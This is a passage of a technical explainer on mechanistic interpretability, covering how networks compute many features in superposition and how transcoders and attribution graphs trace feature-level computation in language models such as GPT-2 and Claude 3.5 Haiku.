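A smaller p reduces these errors, but it also reduces the number of neurons each pair shares, which is dp² in a layer of d neurons. Hänni and colleagues set p to log² m / √d. Each pair then shares about log⁴ m neurons regardless of the layer's width, while the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A width of about log⁸ m / ε² is therefore enough. For large m, this is far below the m(m − 1)/2 neurons needed to give every pair its own neuron.

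"Large" here means very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features, using base-2 logarithms. If ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, ignoring constant factors, which is more than the 500 billion pairs that a million features have. The guarantee covers the worst pair on the worst input, and typical errors can be acceptable at much smaller widths, as in the example above. The theorem therefore doesn't give a useful estimate of the width a real model needs.

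It also assumes that each input feature has its own coordinate. In a language model, the features would arrive in superposition, so every neuron would pick up some stray input when reading them. Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of about √m / ε², times logarithmic factors, is enough in that case, though their abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3).

### Random layers already contain the ANDs

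Hänni and colleagues also proved that the AND of every pair of features can be read from a wide enough layer before any training, when its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution and its biases are zero. For each pair, the readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs.

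This works because two weights with the same sign reinforce each other. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other features are on. When both features are on, the average activation is 0.80 in the same-sign neurons and 0.33 in the opposite-sign neurons. When only one is on, it is 0.40 in both groups. The difference between the groups is therefore 0.47 when both features are on and zero otherwise, and multiplying it by a constant gives the AND.

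Hänni and colleagues suggest that such accidental features could explain why probes on language models can detect when exactly one of two arbitrarily chosen concepts is present. They also caution that a model may not use every feature that sparse autoencoders find in it.

Errors are a bigger problem when a network repeats the process over many layers, because each layer passes its errors to the next. After each step, Hänni and colleagues insert an extra layer that moves nearly correct values back towards 0 or 1. With these layers, a network about m^(2/3) s² neurons wide can imitate a logical circuit that handles m features at each step, on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the published argument for this result as a sketch with draft supporting material.

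### Why computing costs more than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024) looked for a limit on this sharing in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They proved that for a network to compute a chosen list of N ANDs, in order, its weights must contain at least about N log N bits of information.

The proof counts the possible tasks, each of which is an ordered list of ANDs to compute. If two different lists shared the same weights, the network would behave identically on both and get at least one wrong, so each list needs its own setting of the weights. N different ANDs can be listed in N! orders, so the weights must have at least N! possible settings, which takes log₂(N!) bits. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million weights at eight bits each. A single square weight matrix would need about 1,520 rows and columns.

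More generally, d neurons connected to d others have d² weights, so a network of fixed depth and precision needs at least about √(N log N) neurons to compute N features. Equivalently, d neurons can compute at most about d² / log d features. The bound holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below half, because Adler and Shavit can choose a large set of tasks whose correct answers differ on many inputs.

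Storing features takes far fewer dimensions than computing them. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a d-dimensional space grows exponentially with d, so about log N dimensions can record which of N features are on, if few are on at once. The directions can be random, because storage requires no particular relation between features. Computing "a AND b" but not "a AND c" requires weights that encode which inputs to combine, and the number of weights grows only with the square of the width.

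Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to the limit, with about √N log N neurons. They assign each AND a small random set of neurons, called its code, and route both of its inputs there. Every neuron in the code computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and further steps average the copies and remove the noise. The results are exact, so many such computations can be chained without errors building up.

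An input that feeds many ANDs would have to go to many codes, which would cause too much interference. So the construction gives any input that affects more than N^(1/4) outputs (about 32 when N is a million) its own reusable code, much like the random groups of Hänni and colleagues. The basic construction allows only two inputs to be on at once. Allowing v of them multiplies the number of neurons by about v 2^v log m, which is more than 10,000 for ten active inputs.

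### Reconciling the bounds

The random groups appear to break Adler and Shavit's limit. All the pairs of m features make about m²/2 ANDs, so the lower bound seems to require more than m/√2 neurons, yet Hänni and colleagues use about √m. Their construction allows small errors, but Shi and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the difference, because a cut-off makes any reading exact if it is off by less than 1/2.

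The two results are about different tasks. Computing "every pair" is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to encode which of many lists was chosen. Much of the selection happens in the readouts, which don't count toward the layer's width. Adler and Shavit's network must be able to handle any list, and it must also compress its answers back into a small number of dimensions for the next layer.

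| Result | Task | Neurons, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Storage only | Record which of N features are on | log N |
| Hänni and colleagues | Every pair of m features, each with its own coordinate | log⁸ m / ε² |
| Hänni and colleagues | Every pair of m features, with inputs in superposition | √m / ε², times logarithmic factors |
| Hänni and colleagues | A deep logical circuit with m features per step | m^(2/3) s², times logarithmic factors |
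| Adler and Shavit | Any chosen list of N ANDs | At least √(N log N), at most √N log N |

The lower bound also doesn't apply to every individual function. A particular list of ANDs may have a regular pattern that a small network can use, just as addition has a formula. The bound is more relevant to arbitrary associations, such as which first name goes with which surname, because they have no such pattern.

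### Overlapping codes in small trained networks

*Computation in Superposition* describes a hand-built network that recognises the names of eight athletes with six neurons. Each neuron reads the first names and surnames of four athletes and has a bias of −1, so it fires for any first name and surname from its group. Each athlete belongs to the groups of exactly three neurons, and the network answers "famous" if at least three neurons fire:

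| Name | Neurons that fire | Total minus 2.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3 and 5 | 0.5 | Famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1 and 3 | −0.5 | Not famous |
| Babe Jordan | None | −2.5 | Not famous |

"Peyton Ruth" comes close because the codes for Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth share two neurons. The number of neurons saved grows with the number of athletes, and 64 athletes need only 12 neurons.

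A trained network with six neurons used this method only in part. Some of its neurons worked in pairs, by cancellation. Each first name had a score and the matching surname had the opposite score, for example +1 for "Babe" and −1 for "Ruth". The two neurons computed ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of the scores, so both output zero for a correct match and one was positive for any mismatch. Two such neurons can check any number of names if no first name or surname appears twice. But a later layer can't use their output to identify the athlete, because it is zero for every correct match. A network can therefore check more conjunctions than it has neurons without computing a separate feature for each.

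Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found clearer codes in networks they trained on logical formulas. They call the scheme feature channel coding. In their main example, a network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons had to output "true" if both inputs in at least one of eight pairs were on. Inputs 3 and 11 formed one of these pairs, and both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Neuron 4 also served three other pairs, so its activation alone couldn't show which pair was on.

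Inputs 3 and 4 did not form a pair, and their codes overlapped only in neurons 0 and 4, so turning both inputs on produced a weak "true" signal. Neuron 3 cancelled this signal by pushing the answer towards "false". Its weights for inputs 3 and 4 were both positive, so it fired strongly when both were on. Inputs 3 and 11 did form a pair, and neuron 3 barely fired for them because its weights for those two inputs had opposite signs.

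Adler and colleagues could recover the hidden formula from the weights alone. For each input, they looked for the other input whose weights were most similar, ignoring signs. This identified nearly every pair in networks that had enough training data to learn the formula well.

These networks are better evidence that features share neurons than that sharing reduces the number of neurons needed. The example had 16 neurons for eight pairs, so each pair could have had its own neuron, but the codes still overlapped. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber codes that don't overlap. In a harder test with 16, 32 or 64 neurons and conjunctions of four inputs, errors on the training data began to build up once there were as many conjunctions as neurons. Each network also produced only a single answer, so it didn't have to make every conjunction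 separately readable.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, did require this. He trained networks on universal AND with 100 inputs, of which three were on at a time, and typically 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. The networks learned to solve the task, but not with the sparse random groups of Hänni and colleagues. Every neuron read every input, with one of two weights. In a typical case, the weights were about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair a and b, the neurons fall into four classes, and with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their activations are:

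| a | b | Both weights 0.1 | a 0.1, b −0.25 | a −0.25, b 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two classes, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives the AND exactly. This is close to the readout for random layers, which also adds neurons with matching signs and subtracts the others. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each class. Newgas estimates that when few inputs are on, this dense arrangement makes smaller errors than sparse groups do.

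The solution depended on sparsity, as the theory predicts. When ten or more inputs were on at once, the networks began to use cruder methods, such as outputting 0.4(a + b), especially if they had no more neurons than inputs. The experiment also gave the readout a free weight for each combination of neuron and input pair, which is far more weights than the next layer of a transformer could use to read one MLP.

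### Fifty neurons and 100 ReLUs

One supposed example of computation in superposition turned out not to be one. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Its error was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

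Bhagat and colleagues then found that the network's task was actually to compute ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs linearly. As Shi and colleagues recount, the mixing term arose because the network had a residual connection and stored its inputs in directions that were not quite perpendicular. The network gained its advantage by fitting this term, and the advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing.

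In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and changed the training objective. The network learned only half of the ReLUs when trained with the usual squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error.

The exponent determines whether a few large errors add more to the loss than many moderate ones. Suppose a network can either compute one feature perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so ignoring a feature is better. The fourth powers of the errors add up to 1 and 0.63, so sharing is better. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, starting from 2.5, led to sharing.

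The resulting network gave each input a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. The weights within a code were about 0.34, and the others were about −0.02. To test whether the codes identified the features, the researchers placed one input's activations on the neurons of another input's code. The strongest output then belonged to the second input in every case they tried.

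They also rebuilt the network with just three numbers: one weight for neurons inside a code, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, while the loss of a network that ignores half the inputs was about 28 times as high. Codes they designed themselves worked equally well, so the exact choice of neurons hardly matters as long as the codes overlap little.

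This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but under conditions that the researchers chose for the purpose. On average, only two inputs were on at a time, and the network's outputs were systematically too small, which limited interference. Developers train language models with a different loss from either of these, based on the log probability of the next token, so the experiment doesn't predict which solution a language model would reach.

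### Packing whole circuits into one network

A useful computation often takes several steps, so another line of work tries to fit many small networks into a large one. *Circuits in Superposition* concluded that the number that fit depends on the networks' total number of weights rather than neurons. But its error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* replaced the construction with one that limits the errors.

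Suppose each small circuit is c neurons wide, the large network is d neurons wide, and only z circuits are active on any input. The corrected construction copies every circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network and reads it back by averaging the copies. Neurons from the same circuit never share a network neuron, because they tend to be active together. Neurons from two different circuits share at most one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of circuits that fit is about

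T = d² / (z² c²)

For example, a network 10,000 neurons wide could give separate neurons to 1,000 circuits of width 10. If only two are active at once, the formula allows about 250,000 circuits. This agrees with Adler and Shavit's result that computing capacity grows roughly with the square of the width.

The main source of error appears only from the second layer onwards. In the first layer, active circuits spill a little activation into inactive ones. The next layer still applies the inactive circuits' weights to this stray activation, which sends some of it back into the active circuits as noise. The noise grows with the total number of circuits, not just the number that are active. It stays manageable only if inactive circuits do not respond to small inputs. The trained examples above all had a single layer of shared neurons, so they did not have this problem.

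A practical test suggests that the formula overestimates how many circuits a small network can hold. *Rotations in Superposition* sets the weights of a network by hand so that it performs many small rotations. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers reported that the scheme worked when T(c/d)² was below about 0.004. If this cut-off applied to the example above, the network could hold 4,000 circuits instead of 250,000. Sharing neurons would fit more circuits than giving each circuit its own neurons only if the network were more than 250 times as wide as each circuit, which is why the networks the researcher could run on a laptop left little room for superposition.

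### Evidence from language models

There is no direct evidence that language models use any of these mechanisms to compute more features than they have neurons. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues cite examples of learned mechanisms only from small networks.

The indirect evidence is mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found that language models represent some two-word phrases with a small set of neurons, although no single neuron identifies them. This shows that neurons jointly detect a conjunction, but not that features outnumber neurons. Hänni and colleagues would expect a model that relies heavily on superposition to spread each feature over more neurons than this. They also mention experiments in which small changes to GPT-2's activations barely altered its output, which they call weak evidence that some layers correct errors.

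The study of athletes in Pythia 2.8B comes closest to a direct test. Its one-step explanation is almost the same scheme as the six-neuron network for famous names, and the simple form of that explanation failed because the lookup took several layers. The model could still use shared codes spread over several layers, but the theory predicts the most noise in that case, and the trained examples are least informative about it.

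The theory's assumptions may not hold in language models either. The theory mostly treats features as on or off and requires that few are on at once. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of real features are that sparse.

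## How transcoders replace an MLP with sparse features

When many features share the same neurons, looking at one neuron won't show how an MLP layer turned one feature into another. Sparse autoencoders can pick out the individual features in a layer's input and in its output, but they don't describe how the layer computes the output features from the input features. Transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks that imitate an MLP layer, are meant to describe that computation.

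### Why sparse autoencoders leave a gap

Suppose one SAE finds a feature with direction a in the input to an MLP layer, and another SAE finds a feature in the output that reads along direction b. If the neurons are ReLUs, the effect of a small increase in the first feature on the second is

b · J a = Σ_j (b · w_j)(r_j · a), summed over the active neurons

where J is the layer's Jacobian. Say that only two neurons connect the features, and that their terms are +2 and −1. The link is then 2 when only the first neuron is active, −1 when only the second is, 1 when both are and 0 when neither is. In a real layer the sum can run over thousands of neurons, and a different set of them is active on each input.

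*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text might show that this feature helped activate a later feature, but it wouldn't show whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to have it. Averaging over many texts gives a more general answer but doesn't show what mattered on any particular text.

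### What a transcoder computes

The transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues has the same form as a plain MLP layer:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Here x is the input to the original MLP, and each entry of z is the activation of one transcoder feature. A feature's read direction is its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, and its write direction is its decoder vector, a column of W_dec. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 times as many features as x has entries, while an MLP usually has four times as many neurons.

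Training minimises

L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i(x)

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the MLP's. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A sparse autoencoder has the same form and the same penalty, but its target is its own input. The transcoder has to carry out the MLP's nonlinear step itself because its target is the MLP's output.

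### Why a feature's influence splits into two factors

Let feature i belong to one layer's transcoder and feature k to a later layer's. Before its ReLU, feature k has the value e_k · x + b_k, where e_k is its encoder vector and x is now the residual stream at the later layer. If the earlier transcoder is a good substitute for its MLP, that MLP's share of x is about Σ_i z_i d_i plus a constant, where d_i is the decoder vector of feature i. The contribution of feature i to feature k is therefore

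z_i (d_i · e_k)

The first factor depends on the text, while the second depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. In contrast, the link between the SAE features changed whenever a different set of neurons was active.

The model rescales the stream before each layer, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as multiplication by a constant. If an attention head carries the feature to another position, the feature's contribution becomes z_i α (M d_i · e_k), where the fixed matrix M describes what the head copies and α, which depends on the text, is how strongly the head attends from one position to the other.

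For example, take a stream with two dimensions. One early feature marks a semicolon and has the decoder vector (0.8, 0). Another marks a recent year and has the decoder vector (0.1, 0.4). A later feature has the encoder vector (1, 1) and a bias of −1, so its connections to the two early features are 0.8 and 0.5:

| Semicolon activation | Year activation | Semicolon's contribution | Year's contribution | Total with bias | Later feature |
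|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At normal strength, the later feature fires only when both early features are on, so it computes an AND in the same way as a single ReLU neuron. The computation is still nonlinear because the ReLU stops at zero. In the third row, the semicolon contributes 0.8, but removing it would lower the later feature by only 0.3. The transcoder's advantage is that each new feature has one threshold to track, instead of the thresholds of all the neurons the original layer used.

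### Early results in small models

The semicolon example is a simplified version of a feature that Dunefsky and colleagues found in the smallest GPT-2 model. They picked features at random from a transcoder in the ninth of the model's twelve layers and tried to work out what each responded to without reading the text that activated it. One feature received strong contributions from semicolon features at the same position. It also received contributions, through attention heads, from features for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier positions. The team guessed that it fired on semicolons between academic citations, then confirmed this by reading the texts.

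To label the earliest features, researchers took the dot product of each feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding, the vector that first represents the token. For one feature, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which are endings of mostly Polish surnames.

They also compared transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 and two Pythia models. For a given number of active features, swapping in a transcoder raised the model's loss by no more than swapping in an SAE did. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features showed a clear pattern. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context. These differences are modest, and the team tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

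Dunefsky and colleagues then returned to GPT-2's comparison of years, which Hanna and colleagues had traced to a group of neurons. They kept only the transcoder features, or only the neurons, whose activations varied most across 100 start years. When they kept fewer than 24, the features performed better than the same number of neurons. The main features each fired for start years in a certain range and raised the scores of years after that range. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. Even the full transcoder did not perform as well as the original layer, so its simpler account of the comparison is incomplete.

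### Adding a linear path

Sparsity limits how well a transcoder can imitate an MLP. Near any given input, a transcoder with 32 active features can respond to changes in at most 32 directions, while an MLP with thousands of active neurons can respond to far more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear path, or skip connection, that runs alongside the sparse features:

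f(x) = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, which fixes the number of active features without a sparsity penalty. The matrix W_skip has no sparsity constraint. A linear map can't create a new feature, so W_skip can compute the part of the layer's output that only recombines existing ones. Paulo and colleagues believe that the sparse features then don't have to reproduce this linear part.

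They compared skip transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, with 32 features active at a time:

| Model | Detection score, SAE | Detection score, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The detection score measures how well a language model can judge which texts activate a feature from a description of that feature. On Pythia-160M, a plain transcoder already scored 78.7%, so most of the gain in interpretability came from predicting the MLP's output rather than from the linear path. But the plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did, and adding the linear path made it better than the SAE on this measure. The gain in interpretability may depend on the test, since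 Ye and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE and plain transcoder features scored almost the same on Gemma 2 2B.

### Features that write to several layers

Models often strengthen the same feature in one layer after another. A separate transcoder for each layer then shows a long chain of near-copies. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened these chains with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

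a^l = JumpReLU(W_enc^l x^l)

ŷ^l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} a^k

Here x^l is the stream at layer l, a^l holds the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ^l is the estimate of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. The training objective is the sum of the reconstruction errors of all the layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for strongly active features.

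On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced them all with features in layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from the input to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read but can hide something the model does. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, which the CLT graph doesn't show.

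Training a CLT takes a lot of compute because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million features for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours.

Swapping every MLP for its CLT estimate gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model, using 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its top prediction matched the original's about half the time on a fairly demanding test, which covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model whose predictions differ this often is a weak basis for explaining a particular answer. Part of the difficulty is that errors build up, because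 each layer receives the imperfect output of the layers before it.

### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model in two ways. First, they run the original model and add error terms, which restore whatever the CLT missed at each layer and position. Second, they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at the original model's values. Attention and normalisation are nonlinear because the stream affects how strongly each position attends to the others and how much the model rescales each vector. Holding these numbers constant makes both operations linear.

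The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match even if the features are poor, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

The only nonlinearity left between one feature and another is the threshold of each feature. An attribution graph draws the connections, with an edge from s to t of strength

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

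This is the two-factor formula again. The weight w_{s→t} is the sum over every direct route from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its value before the threshold. The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the error terms and the scores for possible next tokens. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes and losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

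An error term has no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Freezing attention leaves a different gap: the graph shows what information reached a position but not why attention moved it there. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since added interpretable attention to these graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can now generate them.

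Researchers can also use error terms to compare types of transcoder. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features alone, without passing through error terms. On one prompt, it was 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by several AI companies and research groups, found that CLTs usually did better on GPT-2 even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically.

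Skip transcoders reconstructed GPT-2's MLP outputs more accurately than plain transcoders but generally had no better replacement scores. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the linear path passes on errors from earlier layers. The linear path still gave some benefit on a small Llama model.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin or worked out the state first.

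The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which make the model more likely to output the name of a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features both fed into "say Austin" features. A shortcut also ran from the Dallas features towards Austin without passing through the Texas features.

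To check these steps in the original model, the researchers pushed groups of features below zero and measured what changed:

| Features suppressed | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas fell, "say a capital" barely changed | Other state capitals |
| "Capital" | "Say a capital" fell, Texas barely changed | Not described here |
| "Say a capital" | "Say Austin" fell | Words that are not capitals |

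The answers fit the graph. Without Dallas, the model still named a capital, but not the right state's. Without "say a capital", it no longer named a capital. "Say Austin" therefore works much like the AND in the worked example, with one input for the place and one for the kind of answer.

To test the middle step more directly, the researchers took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, switched them on in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because Dallas was still in the prompt. Some swaps to places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

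The researchers labelled and grouped the features before running these tests, which makes the agreement more convincing. But their way of intervening guarantees some of the effects on other features, so they give more weight to the changes in the model's answers. They also chose a prompt on which the method worked well, and it gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same Texas step, alongside shortcuts, in another model, Gemma 2 2B.

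"Texas" in this account is a set of features that the researchers grouped by hand. This is often necessary because transcoder features tend to be narrower than the concepts people look for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a similar case in GPT-2's comparison of years, where one CLT feature affected the prediction only for start years from 6 to 14.

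### Features that need an intermediate step

A transcoder feature applies a threshold to a sum, so it has the same limit that prevents a single ReLU neuron from computing "exactly one". If a feature takes two numbers as separate inputs and fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

Ameisen and colleagues found what they call lookup table features in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one such feature fires when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. It then activates features for sums ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit was wrong.

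A gated neuron can avoid this limit by multiplying its two readings, as the "exactly one" neuron does. A transcoder might therefore need lookup features for a step that the original model carries out differently.

Composition in several steps also appears in open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders for five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After one of their prompts, "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because the word after it is "accountant". In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the model had written either word, and they fed into features that favour "an".

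Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts the models had completed correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely on prompts the models had got wrong, while multiplying random features did not help. Much of this influence must pass through intermediate features, rather than come from the "accountant" features writing directly in a direction that raises the score of "an". When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all other features frozen, the effects were much weaker.

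The 14B model usually chose "an" correctly, and the two smallest models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models were in between and had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded. In those two models, the step from "accountant" to "an" seems to exist, but the features that should start it are often inactive.

### Connections that hold for every input

An attribution graph explains one prompt. The fixed factor in the two-factor formula promises something more general, namely a map of which features can activate which others on any text. For a CLT, the fixed connection between features s and t is

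V_st = (Σ_l d_s^l) · e_t

where d_s^l is the vector that s writes to layer l, and the sum covers the layers from s up to the one before t. Ameisen and colleagues call these connections virtual weights.

Many virtual weights between features are meaningless, because millions of features share a residual stream with only thousands of dimensions. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, ignoring sign. But among a million random directions, the one closest to a given feature would have a cosine of nearly 0.08, so chance alone can produce connections larger than some real ones. These chance connections, called interference weights, have no effect on the model's behaviour if the two features are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that favours names of games, and many led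 to features with no clear relation to games.

One remedy is to weight each connection by how often the two features are active together:

score = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over many texts. A virtual weight of 3 between features that never occur together scores 0. A weight of 0.5 scores 1 if the source is always at strength 2 when the target is active. Ranking by this score made the connections of the game feature much easier to interpret. But the score misses inhibition. If a source has a weight of −3 and always switches its target off, the two are never active together, so this important connection also scores 0.

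Another remedy is to study a narrow task. When the researchers kept only features active on two-digit additions, most of the connections made sense, such as those from lookup features to features for the matching sums. Interference remains a central obstacle for language in general. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs, which include only features active on the prompt, mainly to avoid interference.

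Interference can also harm a trained model. *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a virtual weight that raises the score of a particular token after "IN", although that token never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Training would not push the weight to be large if it could set each virtual weight separately, but features in superposition share parameters, so changing one connection also changes others.

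## Whether transcoders show the model's own computation

Training scores a transcoder on how closely its output matches the MLP's and on how few features it uses. Neither score measures whether the transcoder computes its output the way the MLP does, so it can match the MLP on ordinary text while using a different method. An explanation based on such a transcoder would describe the transcoder's computation, not the model's. It could also give wrong predictions about unusual text, where the two outputs may differ. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses the term mechanistic faithfulness for computing the output the same way the model does.

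Olah argues that sparse autoencoders carry less of this risk, because they only describe what an activation contains. A poor set of SAE features makes the activation harder to understand but implies nothing about how the model computed it. Still, a transcoder has a single nonlinear step and has to match the model's activations at its layer, so it has less room to use a different method from the model's than if it only had to match the final answer.

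A transcoder can still fail in three ways. It can use the wrong mechanism, computing a layer's output by a rule that the layer doesn't follow. It can skip a step, so that an early feature appears to produce a late one directly when the model uses a feature in between. Or it can describe the right computation with far more features than necessary. Researchers have clearly demonstrated the first two failures only in toy networks, where they know the correct explanation. The evidence for them in ordinary language models is indirect. The third failure occurs when transcoders are used to describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

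### A memorised data point

Olah began with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input with two ReLU neurons:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each input is zero or lies between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer recovered the original neurons almost exactly, with one feature for the positive part of each input and one for the negative part.

Olah then repeated one data point, p, until it made up 5% of the training data. Its first three inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. The original layer treats p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a feature that adds

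p ReLU(λ p · x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. This "datapoint feature" fires when x resembles p, and it writes p. The features for the first three inputs also changed, so that they no longer fired on p.

The sparsity penalty explains the change. The original method needs three active features to handle p, and the datapoint feature handles it alone. Some made-up weights show the trade-off. Let the datapoint feature's activation be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and let the feature for x₁ have the activation ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), with the same pattern for x₂ and x₃. For inputs of 0 or 1, the results are:

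| First three inputs | Correct output | Active features, original method | Active features, with datapoint feature | Output with datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

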